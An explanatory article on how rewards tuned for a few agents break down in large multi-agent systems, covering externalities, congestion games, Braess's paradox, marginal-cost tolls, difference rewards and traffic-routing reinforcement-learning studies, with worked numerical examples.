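# Why rewards and objectives tuned for a few agents fail when many are deployed

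## What does it mean for an objective to break as agents are added?

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that act in one environment at the same time, such as robots on a warehouse floor, delivery vehicles on a road network, or copies of a language model working on the same code. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, and its objective is whatever its designers built, trained or instructed it to achieve. Designers usually settle on an objective with a handful of agents, because small trials are cheap. The same objective can then give poor results with a few hundred agents, even when only the number of agents, N, has changed and the task and each individual agent are the same.

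Much of the research on this problem uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action, then the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, and a learning algorithm keeps adjusting the policy to increase the total reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) puts several learning agents into a shared environment, where each agent's reward may depend on what all of them do. In *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) point out that success for a single agent means a higher total reward, but when there are many agents, raising one agent's reward can lower another's, so the designer has to define the goal for the whole system and then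 find rewards that lead to it.

Their foraging example shows the two common ways to assign rewards. Two agents collect items scattered on a grid, and each step slightly reduces their reward. Under an individual reward, each agent earns points only for the items it picks up, so it can earn more by going after an item next to its partner, even though collecting everything then takes longer. Under a shared reward, both agents receive the full team score no matter who picks up an item, so the best plan is to divide the grid between them.

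### A worked example

Suppose that each agent gains 10 points per step by working, but takes 0.1 points from every other agent because its work uses a little of the floor space, bandwidth or queue they share. The 0.1 is an externality, meaning a harm or benefit to others that an agent's own objective does not count. The economist Thomas Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, called the effect of a person's choice on that person's own payoff the "internality", which here is the 10 points.

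Each of the N agents contributes 10 per step, minus 0.1 for each of the other N − 1 agents, so the total per step is N × (10 − 0.1 × (N − 1)).

| N | Each agent's net points per step | Total per step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.8 | 29.4 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 91 |
| 50 | 5.1 | 255 |
| 80 | 2.1 | 168 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | −19.9 | −5,970 |

The total peaks at 50 or 51 agents, reaches zero at 101 and is negative beyond that. No agent has a reason to stop, however low the total falls. An agent that pauses gives up its own 10 points and is still harmed by the others, so at N = 300 its score would fall from −19.9 to −29.9. Everybody working is therefore an equilibrium, a state in which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. If all 300 stopped together, each would score zero, which is far better than −19.9.

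This is the many-person version of the prisoner's dilemma. Schelling described it using a number k, the size of the smallest group that can gain by holding back while everyone else carries on. Here k is 102. If 102 of the 300 agents stop, those 102 end up a tenth of a point better off than before, and the 198 that kept working do better still. With fewer than 102 agents in the environment, no such group can exist, so the same payoff rule creates a prisoner's dilemma with 102 agents but not with three.

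The arithmetic changes if an agent that quits also escapes the harm, as a vehicle does when it leaves the road. Working is then worthwhile as long as an agent's net points are above zero, so agents keep joining until there are about 101, twice the best number, and the total gain has vanished. Economists find the same result in fisheries, where fishing effort under open access increases until no profit is left, according to the University of Oslo lecture notes *Resource Economics* (2013). In *Harvesting the Commons*, each herder's herd shrinks towards nothing as more herders share a pasture, but the combined herd grows until the pasture yields no net gain. The straight-line harm in the example is a simplification, and adding agents need not end in total ruin. Vahmian and Paarporn (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games*, modelled several populations drawing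 on one resource and found that the resource always gets worse at equilibrium as populations multiply, but that under some conditions it never runs out.

### Why a trial with three agents does not reveal the problem

At N = 3, the externality lowers the total from 30 points to 29.4. This 2% loss is easy to mistake for noise, and anyone who extrapolates from 9.8 points per agent will expect a total of 980 from a hundred agents, whereas the formula gives 10.

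Measuring a three-agent trial more accurately would not help much, because a sound objective and a faulty one can produce identical behaviour with so few agents. Suppose the faulty objective is corrected so that each agent subtracts the harm it does to others. With three agents, that harm is 0.2 against a gain of 10, so the agent works, just as it does under the faulty objective. The corrected agent has reason to stop only once the harm exceeds 10, which happens at N = 102, so repeating the trial with three agents will not distinguish the two objectives.

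*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a formal proof that safety is "not compositional": two agents can each be safe on every input yet form an unsafe system when combined. The proof needs only two agents, so it doesn't address what happens as more are added, but it does show that safe agents don't guarantee a safe system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises deployers to test for behaviour that emerges from interaction even if each agent has passed its own evaluation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing all the agents together in their planned deployment configuration over many rounds of interaction, since failures caused by interaction take time to build up.

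### Number and density

Density, the number of agents per unit of space or capacity, can stay constant while N grows. In the worked example, every agent harms every other, so each agent's loss depends only on N. If each agent harmed only its two nearest neighbours and the floor grew with the fleet, each would lose 0.2 at any fleet size, and the total would be 9.8N, with no peak. Adding robots to a fixed floor raises both N and density, so such an experiment cannot separate their effects.

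Some experiments separate the number of agents from the density of targets. *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) went from 2 to 128 agents on a grid and enlarged the grid to keep the density roughly the same. The number of agents can also affect the score through the scoring formula itself. *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) trained teams of identical copies of a small language model. Adding up the members' individual scores would have favored larger teams merely for being larger, so the paper scored each team on whether at least one member succeeded. It also penalized successful teams according to the fraction of their token allowance they used (tokens are the units of text a model generates), so successful teams that used half their allowance received the same penalty whatever their size.

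### Three failures that look alike

A graph on which performance falls as N rises has at least three possible explanations, and they call for different repairs.

The objective may be wrong at that N. The agents do what their rewards favour, they do it competently, and the total is poor. Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, measure this by comparing an equilibrium with the best outcome that a central designer could arrange. In their two-person prisoner's dilemma each player bears a cost of 4 at equilibrium and could bear 2, so selfish play doubles the bill. One of the experiments by Jha and colleagues shows the same thing in language models. Each of four copies held one private number, and the team had to return all four in order. With a shared reward, teams succeeded 93% of the time. With an individual reward, which paid an agent only when its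 own list was correct, they succeeded 13% of the time. An agent's own number is of use only to its teammates, so over the course of training more and more agents read the incoming messages first, and many ended up never sending anything. They had learned their objective quite well. In a second task, a search for the exit of a maze that any agent could find alone, individual rewards did about as well as shared ones. So the fault lay in how the reward fitted the task, and four agents were already enough to bring it out. (The experiments cover two tasks and small models, with one training run per condition.)

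In a learning failure, by contrast, the objective is sound but the agents never find the behaviour that would satisfy it. The grid experiment by Pezzetti and colleagues is a clear case because the agents moved independently and could not get in each other's way. MAPPO, a standard MARL algorithm, failed to bring even 70% of eight agents to their targets within two billion interactions. A method that learned how a single agent reaches a single target, then solved a separate matching problem to assign agents to targets, passed 99% with 128 agents, so the goal was attainable.

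Two mechanisms make learning harder as N grows. First, when a team succeeds only if every member does, success becomes less likely with each added agent. If each has an independent 90% chance, three agents succeed together 73% of the time and fifty agents about 0.5% of the time. *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a result of this type for agents with identical interests. When they draw their actions from a bell curve, as many standard learners do, the probability of reaching the goal decays exponentially in N. Second, a shared reward gives each agent a noisy learning signal, because its score also depends on chance variation in what all its teammates do. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, gave each agent an additional, less noisy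 signal and could then train up to 1,500 agents on cloud scheduling and power dispatch, in about ten episodes at every size. They did not change the cooperative objective, which is good evidence that it had not been the obstacle. Their method requires a mathematical model of an efficient system, which many tasks lack.

Small trials can hide learning failures too. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports that a less noisy signal than the shared reward made no difference to teams of three language-model agents. With nine agents, a less noisy signal did better in 24 of 30 comparisons. The two tests used different signals, so team size may not fully explain the difference in results.

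Capacity also limits output, whatever the objective. A doorway that passes one robot per second passes at most sixty a minute, however many are waiting. A capacity limit alone should make total output level off. If output falls below what a smaller fleet achieved, and the surplus robots could have waited out of the way without lowering output, then something besides capacity is reducing it.

### A test for telling them apart

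Andrew Ng's *Machine Learning Yearning* proposes a check for single learners, the "Optimization Verification test", that carries over to many agents with one addition. The test compares the system's score for the outcome it produced with its score for one that people agree is better, such as a human pilot's helicopter manoeuvre. If the better outcome scores higher, the problem lies in the search for high scores. Otherwise, it lies in the score itself.

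To find out why a system does badly with many agents, a designer can keep the number of agents, N, at the large value and look for a better outcome by any means, such as a central planner, a hand-written rule or sending some agents away. If nobody can find one, the limit is probably capacity, though a failed search doesn't prove it. If a better outcome exists, the designer can check whether it gives the agents higher rewards and whether no agent could gain by deviating from it alone. If both are true, the learning failed; otherwise, the objective is wrong.

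In the worked example at N = 300, stopping together raises every agent's reward from −19.9 to zero, so by Ng's comparison alone, the fault would lie with the learning algorithm and not the reward. But any single agent that went back to work would gain 10, so the better outcome would not last.

Real cases can be harder to sort. The number-sharing teams that Jha and colleagues trained with four agents did badly at sixteen under every training method. A hand-written rule (send your number once, wait for fifteen replies, sort) would presumably have worked and scored well under the shared reward, so it looks like what the agents learned did not carry over to the larger team. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025), teams did adequately with one or two agents but far worse with four or five, until the researchers trained the agents one at a time. Some agents then learned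 to stay idle while the rest worked, which suggests both a learning failure and a real limit on how many could usefully work at once. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025), a survival game, is ambiguous. Returns fell as agents joined, and they fell less under individual rewards, which suggests a learning problem, but the agents also collected less food, drink and stone, which suggests scarcity. Since teams of every size earned less than 15% of the available reward, nobody knows what a good team of any size could have achieved.

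### Four causes

Four causes recur in the research. First, agents ignore the harm they do to others, as in selfish routing, where each driver takes the road that is quickest for them. Second, when agents share a score, each can hardly tell what its own action contributed. One response is to use difference rewards, which subtract from the team's score what it would have been without that action. Third, penalties and bonuses weighted for one density of agents work badly at another, which is one reason a robot swarm can have a critical size beyond which extra robots lower its output. Fourth, copies of one model that receive the same information tend to make the same choice at the same moment, so an option that would have suited any one of them turns out badly because they all take it.

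## Why does each agent's best choice clog a shared resource?

Road traffic is the best-understood case of an externality. A driver who picks the quickest route adds a little delay for everyone else on it. Easley and Kleinberg (2012) point out in *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* that the same kind of reasoning applies to sending packets through the internet. It also applies to choosing a server, whether a person or a language model makes the choice.

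### Congestion games

In 1973 the economist Robert Rosenthal described a general class of such situations, called congestion games. Each player picks some resources from a shared set, such as the roads that make up a route. The delay on a resource depends only on how many players picked it. Each player wants to minimize their own total delay.

Rosenthal proved that every such game has an equilibrium in which each player settles on one definite choice. *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow* (Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein, 2005) starts from this result. The proof treats the drivers on each road as if they had joined it one at a time, and assigns the first driver the one-car delay, the second the two-car delay, and so on. It then adds up these delays over all the roads. If one driver switches roads, the sum changes by exactly as much as that driver's own travel time, so every switch that saves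 a driver time lowers the sum. Because there are only finitely many ways to spread the drivers over the roads, the sum can't keep falling forever. Once no single switch lowers it, the drivers are at an equilibrium.

An equilibrium can be wasteful because drivers who switch roads selfishly minimize this same sum, not the total travel time. The sum includes the delay each driver met on joining a road but leaves out the delay that driver then caused to those already there.

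### Two roads

Suppose N drivers travel between the same two towns every morning. The long road takes 60 minutes however many cars are on it. The short road takes 0.6 minutes for every car on it, so ten drivers need 6 minutes each and a hundred need 60.

Drivers who care only about their own time keep taking the short road until there are 100 cars on it. With x of the N drivers on the short road, the total travel time is 0.6x² + 60(N − x) minutes, which is lowest at x = 50, so a planner who wanted the lowest total would stop at 50 cars. The 51st driver would save 29.4 minutes by taking the short road, but would slow the 50 drivers already there by 0.6 minutes each, or 30 minutes in total.

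| N | Drivers on the short road if all are selfish | Average minutes, selfish | Average minutes, best plan | Ratio | Total minutes wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| 75 | 75 | 45 | 40 | 1.13 | 375 |
| 100 | 100 | 60 | 45 | 1.33 | 1,500 |
| 200 | 100 | 60 | 52.5 | 1.14 | 1,500 |
| 400 | 100 | 60 | 56.25 | 1.07 | 1,500 |

With up to 50 drivers, selfish choices minimize total travel time. Beyond that, the total waste grows as 0.6 × (N − 50)² minutes until the number of drivers, N, reaches 100. At that point everyone takes 60 minutes, just as they would if the short road didn't exist. Any further drivers take the long road, as the planner would have them do, so the total waste stays at 1,500 minutes and the waste per driver falls from its peak. Someone testing the objective would therefore see no problem with 50 drivers and a fairly small one per driver with 400.

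### How bad can it get?

The ratio in the table is called the price of anarchy. It is the total delay at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total delay that any plan could achieve. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that it never exceeds 4/3 if the delay on each road is a straight-line function of its traffic. The two-road example at N = 100 therefore has the highest ratio possible for such a network, whatever its size or layout.

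A later, shorter proof shows where the number comes from. Suppose each road carries traffic f at equilibrium, with delay af + b, and would carry traffic g under the best plan, with delay ag + b. At equilibrium, everyone is on a quickest route, so if delays stayed fixed, rerouting everyone according to the best plan would save no time. The total equilibrium delay E is therefore at most the sum of g(af + b) over all roads. That sum exceeds the best plan's total delay B by the sum of a·g(f − g). Since g(f − g) is at most f²/4, the excess is at most E/4. So E ≤ B + E/4, which gives E ≤ 4B/3.

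The number of drivers doesn't appear anywhere in this bound, which is reassuring, but the conditions matter.

- Each driver must be a negligible part of the traffic. With whole vehicles of equal size, Awerbuch and colleagues showed that the worst case rises to 2.5, and to about 2.618 if some users bring more traffic than others.
- The delays must be straight lines. Suppose the short road takes 60 × (x/100)¹⁰ minutes, so that it flows freely until it is nearly full and then seizes up. A hundred selfish drivers still average 60 minutes, while a planner who sent 21 of them the long way would get the average down to about 17. With steeper curves the ratio has no limit. Roughgarden and Tardos did find a different guarantee that covers any delay that never falls as traffic grows: selfish drivers lose no more time in total than twice as many drivers would under the best plan.
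- Everybody has to travel. The bound compares two ways of routing the same traffic, so it doesn't cover losses that arise because too many agents are taking part in the first place.

### Braess's paradox

Adding capacity can make congestion worse, depending on the number of drivers, N. The mathematician Dietrich Braess published this example in 1968. Two routes lead from start to finish. The northern route starts on a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and ends on a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the wide road first and the narrow one second. Drivers split evenly between the routes, so each trip takes N/200 + 45 minutes.

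Now somebody builds a link from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one, and the link is so short that crossing it takes no time. Drivers can now take both narrow roads instead of a wide one. With up to 4,500 drivers, a narrow road takes no more than 45 minutes even if every car is on it, so no driver has a reason to use a wide road. Everyone takes the link, and the trip takes N/50 minutes.

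| N | Minutes without the link | Minutes with the link |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 60 |
| 4,000 | 65 | 80 |
| 4,500 | 67.5 | 90 |
| 6,000 | 75 | 90 |
| 9,000 | 90 | 90 |

With fewer than 3,000 drivers, the link shortens everyone's trip. Between 3,000 and 9,000 it slows everyone down, and beyond 9,000 nobody uses it. At 4,000, a single driver who returns to a wide road needs 85 minutes instead of 80, according to HEGL's *Braess’s Paradox as a Routing Problem*, an explainer from a mathematics lab in Heidelberg. So nobody leaves the link, although all 4,000 would have shorter trips if it closed.

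The link can still shorten the average trip slightly at that size. The best plan is to send 500 drivers over it and the rest around, for an average of 64.7 minutes. But those 500 would get home in 45 minutes and the other 3,500 in 67.5, so the others would start using the link too.

The effect also occurs outside traffic. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a weight hanging from springs and strings. Cutting one taut string makes the weight rise.

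### Charging each driver for the harm

One fix is to charge drivers for the delay they cause others. If x cars use a road and each takes time t(x), their total travel time is x·t(x). One more car raises that total by about t(x) + x·t′(x), where t′(x) is the increase in each car's travel time per added car. The first term is the new driver's own travel time, which the driver already takes into account. The marginal-cost toll equals the second term, which is the delay the new car causes the other drivers.

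On the short road, t′ is 0.6, so the toll is worth 0.6x minutes. A driver now compares the short road's travel time plus toll, 0.6x + 0.6x, with the 60 minutes of the long road. The two are equal at x = 50, which is where the planner would stop. With 40 drivers the toll is 24 minutes, too little to move anyone to the long road, so all 40 stay on the short road, as they should. In Braess's network with 4,000 drivers, the toll on each narrow road is 22.5 minutes. All three routes then total 90 minutes including tolls, and 500 drivers use the link.

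This works in general because when total delay is as low as possible, shifting a few cars from one route to another can't reduce it, so no route in use has a higher marginal cost than any alternative. Drivers who pay the toll face that marginal cost as the price of a route, so none of them wants to switch. Roughgarden and Tardos trace the result to work from the 1950s and 1960s. It requires that a road's total delay rise ever more steeply as traffic grows, which it usually does.

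Human drivers may not welcome the toll. At N = 100, each driver on the short road spends 30 minutes driving and pays the equivalent of another 30, so everyone is exactly as badly off as before. The toll revenue is worth the full 1,500 minutes saved, and drivers benefit only if someone returns it to them. Artificial agents avoid this problem because the toll is only a number subtracted from a reward, and the fleet's owner keeps the time saved.

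To set the toll, a designer has to know how many cars are on the road and how much delay one more would add at that level of traffic. With human drivers the designer also needs an exchange rate between minutes and money, which differs from person to person. Freezing the toll at a figure from a small trial goes wrong. In a trial with 20 drivers the harm comes to about 12 minutes. If the toll stays at 12 when 100 drivers turn up, 80 of them take the short road and the average is 50.4 minutes, better than 60 but well short of 45. Other networks can be less forgiving. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, cite a finding that tolls set too low can perform about as badly as no tolls at all. (A flat toll of 30 minutes would happen to work at every N in the two-road case, because the long road never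 slows down. But nobody could arrive at that figure without knowing how the short road behaves with 50 cars on it.)

*Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* shows that designers can beat the worst-case ratio of 4/3 without collecting any money, using only changes that make roads slower. They must choose these changes before an adversary picks the amount of traffic, and the added delay counts toward the total delay.

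### Does the toll need a central authority?

In the standard model, the toll on a road depends only on that road's traffic, so an operator can set it with a roadside counter and an estimate of the delay curve. The operator doesn't need to know where anyone is going, or even N. Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026) use the same structure in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*. Their routing game has 400 combinations of trip and route, but travel times depend only on the traffic on 56 road segments. A model that learned a compact summary of the population predicted rewards better than models that didn't fully use this structure.

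The objection is stronger in realistic traffic, where cars on different roads meet at junctions. In one simulation by Psarou and colleagues, a vehicle waiting at a yield sign was delayed 9.6 seconds by another that had set off later on a different route, an effect that a road-by-road formula misses. The researchers instead measured the harm each vehicle caused by rerunning the simulation without it and comparing the other vehicles' travel times. This requires access to the whole simulator, but only during training. Afterwards, the vehicles choose routes based on what they observe.

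### When vehicles learn their routes

Researchers at Jagiellonian University in Kraków have run a series of experiments on this question in a traffic simulator. Each experiment begins with simulated human drivers who gradually learn which route is quickest. Some of the cars then become autonomous vehicles that learn routes by reinforcement learning, usually while the humans' habits stay fixed.

The smallest experiment in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) had 22 cars and two routes. When all the humans took the shorter route, they averaged 53.1 seconds, which was both an equilibrium and the best possible plan. A single learning vehicle soon took the shorter route too, with every algorithm tested. When ten of the 22 cars were learning, two of seven algorithms came reasonably close to the best plan after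 thousands of simulated days, averaging 54.0 and 57.4 seconds across all cars. The other five left the average between 67 and 72 seconds, and some algorithms began to fail with only three to five learners. Selfish choice was already optimal here, so the failure came from the learning rather than the objective.

A marginal-cost reward, which also counts the delay a learner causes to all the others, still helped. With ten learners among 22 cars, Psarou and colleagues recorded average travel times of 62 to 66 seconds for selfish learners and 64 to 70 for the humans around them, depending on the algorithm. With the marginal-cost reward, the learners averaged 58 to 59 seconds and the humans 51 to 52. The researchers checked all 1,024 combinations of routes and found the same equilibrium under both rewards, so the added term helped by giving the learners a clearer signal, not by shifting the equilibrium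 as a toll would. On the road network of Saint-Arnoult, a French town where the selfish equilibrium does differ from the optimum, ten learners among 111 vehicles barely changed the total travel time, which fell from 27,494 seconds to 27,489.

Larger fleets have a visible effect. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) turned 377 of 1,200 drivers in the Hungarian town of Csömör into learners. In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) did the same with 40% of the 1,035 vehicles in a simulation of Ingolstadt. The changes below are relative to the days before the learners arrived.

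| Network | What the learners' reward counted | Learners' travel time | Humans' travel time | Everyone's travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csömör | Own time | 4.6% shorter | 0.7% longer | 1.0% shorter |
| Csömör | Average time of all traffic | 23.1% longer | 0.3% shorter | 7.1% longer |
| Ingolstadt | Own time | 3.7% shorter | 1.7% longer | 0.5% shorter |
| Ingolstadt | Own time plus a tenth of the harm to others | 3.8% shorter | 1.1% longer | 0.9% shorter |

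Selfish fleets left human drivers worse off but made traffic as a whole slightly faster, which is unexpected under the simple theory. The likely reason is that the simulated humans weren't already at a perfect equilibrium. In Csömör they chose partly at random, so a more careful optimizer could improve overall traffic while helping itself. Rewarding every vehicle with the average for all traffic produced by far the worst result in the table, even though it sounds like the public-spirited option.

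In Ingolstadt, adding a small penalty for harm cut the loss to humans by about a third, which is well outside the variation between runs. The gain for traffic as a whole was not clearly larger than that variation, and the learners gained almost nothing.

The theory recommends subtracting all of the harm a vehicle causes from its reward, but the best results came from subtracting a tenth of it. Subtracting a fifth gained the humans another 0.1 percentage points but lost 0.5 for traffic as a whole, and even higher weights made the total worse. The problem is probably in the learning rather than the objective. When all of the harm is subtracted, a vehicle's reward equals minus the total travel time, plus a term that its own choice can't affect, so any change of route that raises its reward lowers the total by the same amount. If the total gets worse, the learners have failed to find good routes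 or have got stuck at a poor equilibrium. Noise may be one cause, since each vehicle's harm is a sum of small changes in the travel times of about a thousand others.

Other evidence also suggests that weak learning was part of the problem. *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for routing algorithms, tested four standard methods on three networks, again with 40% of vehicles learning. The humans' travel times rose in every case. The learners beat the earlier all-human average only in the smallest network, Saint-Arnoult, and with only one method (3.12 minutes against 3.15). In Ingolstadt they took 4.55 to 4.81 minutes, compared with an all-human average of 4.21. A crude rule of taking whichever route would be fastest on empty roads did better than all four methods in all three networks. The later study used the same Ingolstadt network and share of learners, but with a different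 algorithm and longer training, and its selfish learners beat the human baseline. So the losses in *URB* can't all have come from a shortage of road space.

Measuring harm by simulation also takes more computation as fleets grow, because each vehicle needs an extra run for each day of training. The roughly 414 learners in Ingolstadt required more than four million runs. Psarou and colleagues cut this to about 2.4 million by charging only the 40% of learners whose choices affected traffic most, and kept about two thirds of the benefit to humans. When they charged only the top 10%, those vehicles were 0.2% slower than before the switch while the uncharged learners were 4.2% faster, so an owner given the choice would prefer not to be charged.

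*Scalable and Reliable Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Assignment* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) points out a further problem with training one agent per traveller: such systems assume a fixed number of agents and need retraining or fine-tuning when demand changes. The paper instead uses one agent for each pair of origin and destination, which decides what fraction of the travellers takes each route, so more travellers increase the flows but not the number of agents. On a standard test network, this method got about 95% closer to equilibrium than conventional ones within ten steps. It still aims for the selfish equilibrium, though, so with 100 drivers and the two roads above, a perfect router of this kind would send all of them down the short road.

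## Why not reward every agent with the team's score?

When agents clog roads because their rewards leave out the harm they do to others, rewarding every agent with the team's score fixes the incentive, since no agent can then gain at the team's expense. But in a large team, an agent can hardly tell which of its own choices changed the score. In the Csömör simulation, rewarding each vehicle with the average for all traffic worked far worse than selfish rewards.

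### Two properties of a good reward

*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) defined a property for each half of this problem. Rewards are factored when a change in one agent's behaviour, with the others' held fixed, raises that agent's reward if and only if it raises the team's score. A reward's learnability is how strongly it responds to the agent's own behaviour divided by how strongly it responds to everyone else's. A shared reward is factored by definition, because each agent's reward is the team's score, but in a team of hundreds its learnability is poor because each agent is only one of many influences on it.

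Designers can easily mistake a weaker condition for factoredness, namely that any change which raises every agent's reward also raises the team's score. Dividing the score among the agents always meets this condition, because the shares add up to the total. But an agent can still gain 1 point by a move that makes the others lose 5. In the earlier example of 300 agents, the individual scores add up to the team's total, but that total is −5,970.

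Factoredness covers only one agent's change at a time. If every agent has made its best choice given what the others are doing, no single agent can improve the team's score, but two changing together still might. For example, if a crate takes two robots to lift and neither is near it, neither gains anything by going there alone.

### The difference reward

To get both properties, Wolpert and colleagues rewarded each agent with the team's score minus the score the team would have had without that agent. They called this "wonderful life utility", after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never lived. Later papers call it the difference reward.

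The difference reward is factored because the subtracted score doesn't depend on what the agent does, so any change in the agent's behaviour changes its reward and the team's score by the same amount. The difference reward is also more learnable than the shared reward, because most of what the other agents do affects the team's score and the subtracted score equally and cancels out.

When the team's score is a sum of individual payoffs, a little algebra shows what the reward contains. Let u be agent i's own payoff, let v be the payoffs of all the others added together, and let w be what the others would have received in total if agent i had been absent. The team's score is u + v with agent i and w without it, so

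D = (u + v) − w = u − (w − v).

The last bracket is what the others lose because agent i is present, so the difference reward is the agent's own payoff minus the harm it does to others. On a road, that harm is the marginal-cost toll, worked out for one whole car. If the agent helps the others, the bracket is negative and the reward includes the benefit.

Suppose four robots can use one loading dock. When x of them use it, each scores 11 − 2x points, and a robot that stays away scores nothing.

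| Robots at the dock | Own payoff of each | Harm each does to the others | Difference reward | Team's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | −3 | 12 |

Robots rewarded only for their own payoff all use the dock, since even the fourth earns 3 points there. With difference rewards, the fourth robot does better by staying away, and the team scores 15 instead of 12. In a fleet of three, individual and difference rewards would have led to the same behaviour. A shared reward also favours leaving the dock to three robots, but the score can change whenever any of the other three tries something new, so a robot learning from it has to work out which changes it caused.

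### The bar experiment

The economist W. Brian Arthur posed the El Farol bar problem in 1994. People want to go to a bar only when it isn't crowded, and each has to guess what the rest will do. If most of them expect a quiet night, most of them turn up and the bar is packed. (Researchers have since tried related puzzles, called minority games, on language models.)

In the version that Wolpert and colleagues simulated, 168 agents each had to pick one of seven nights every week. A night with x visitors was worth x·e^(−x/6), which peaks at about 2.2 with six visitors and falls to 0.44 with 24. Seven nights with six visitors each would take only 42 agents, a quarter of the total, so some crowding is unavoidable. The best plan is to send six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. The seventh night is then worth almost nothing, but the other six are each worth the maximum,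 for a total of 13.24.

Each agent kept an estimate of the reward for every night. After each week, it moved its estimate for the night it had attended towards the reward it received. It then picked its next night at random, weighted towards nights with high estimates, and this weighting grew stronger over time. The study compared three rewards.

- Equal division split each night's value among the agents who came that night, so each received e^(−x/6).
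- The shared reward paid every agent the total value of all seven nights.
- The difference reward paid each agent that total minus what it would have been without the agent. Only the agent's own night changes, so this comes to x·e^(−x/6) − (x − 1)·e^(−(x−1)/6).

The table shows typical results after 2,000 weeks.

| Reward | Attendance | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | Roughly even, about 24 a night | 3.25 |
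| Shared reward | Not yet settled | 6.01 |
| Difference reward | Six on each of six nights, 132 on the other | 13.05 |

Under equal division, scores got worse as the agents learned. An agent's share always shrinks as attendance rises, so agents kept moving from fuller nights to emptier ones until every night was equally overcrowded.

With difference rewards the even spread doesn't last. At 24 agents a night, each agent's reward is −0.058. An agent that moves to another night becomes its 25th visitor and gets a slightly better −0.052, because an extra visitor does less harm on a more crowded night. Agents therefore keep moving to crowded nights until most of them are on the same one. A night with six visitors doesn't draw any more. A seventh would receive a payoff of 0.311 but lower the other six's combined payoff by 0.339, for a difference reward of −0.027. Agents on the packed night get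 almost exactly zero, so they stay there. This arrangement gives 132 of the 168 agents next to nothing, which doesn't matter to the owner of a fleet of robots, but people might object to being treated this way.

The shared reward's 6.01 comes from agents that were still learning. They eventually reached the best plan after about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents needed with the difference reward. In an easier version where only one night had any value, agents took 1,250 weeks with the shared reward, five times as long as with the difference reward.

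Wolpert and colleagues also varied the number of agents, N, in this one-night version and compared the scores at week 2,000. Equal division did badly at every N, since each agent had reason to come on the only night that offered any reward. The shared reward did well with few agents and worse as N rose. Raising N hardly affected the difference reward. They report that large N hurt the shared reward considerably more when all seven nights counted.

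The difference reward was also easy to calculate. It required only the attendance on the agent's own night, whereas the shared reward required the attendance on all seven. Psarou and colleagues reran their simulation without the vehicle in question, but here the calculation only removed the agent from that week's attendance and left everyone else where they were. This ignores how the others might have reacted to the agent's absence, which is a fair approximation in the bar because one agent affects another's future choices only slightly.

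### Later tests

Other researchers have since used the same attendance formula with 100 agents spread over six sections of a beach, where the best possible score is 11.04. They added a local reward, which gives each agent the whole value of its own section. Malialis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems*, found that difference rewards beat both local and shared rewards but levelled off well short of the best score. Rădulescu, Vrancx and Nowé (2017), in *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the test and found difference rewards among the top performers. Their paper gives the earlier result as around 8 and points to a mistake in the formula behind it. But at least one version of the earlier paper prints the formula correctly, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

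Local and shared rewards performed worst in both papers. Malialis and colleagues tested 1,000 agents on 20 sections, with ten or twenty moves to settle, and found difference rewards better than either by orders of magnitude. A reward they designed did better still. It groups the sections and penalizes agents more heavily for overfilling a section, by an amount that depends on the section's group.

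Unlike difference rewards, this design requires the designer to know in advance where the surplus agents should go. Rădulescu and colleagues showed this on a small road network, where 50 agents chose among three routes that shared some roads. In one of the task's two versions, none of the groupings they tried reached the best score. Difference rewards reached it in both.

### Why the noise grows with the number of agents

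Many algorithms in this field are policy-gradient methods. They make the actions an agent took in a trial more likely if the score was high and less likely if it was low. One trial gives only a rough estimate of how the policy should change, so these methods average over many trials. They need more trials when the estimate has higher variance, meaning that it differs more from one trial to the next.

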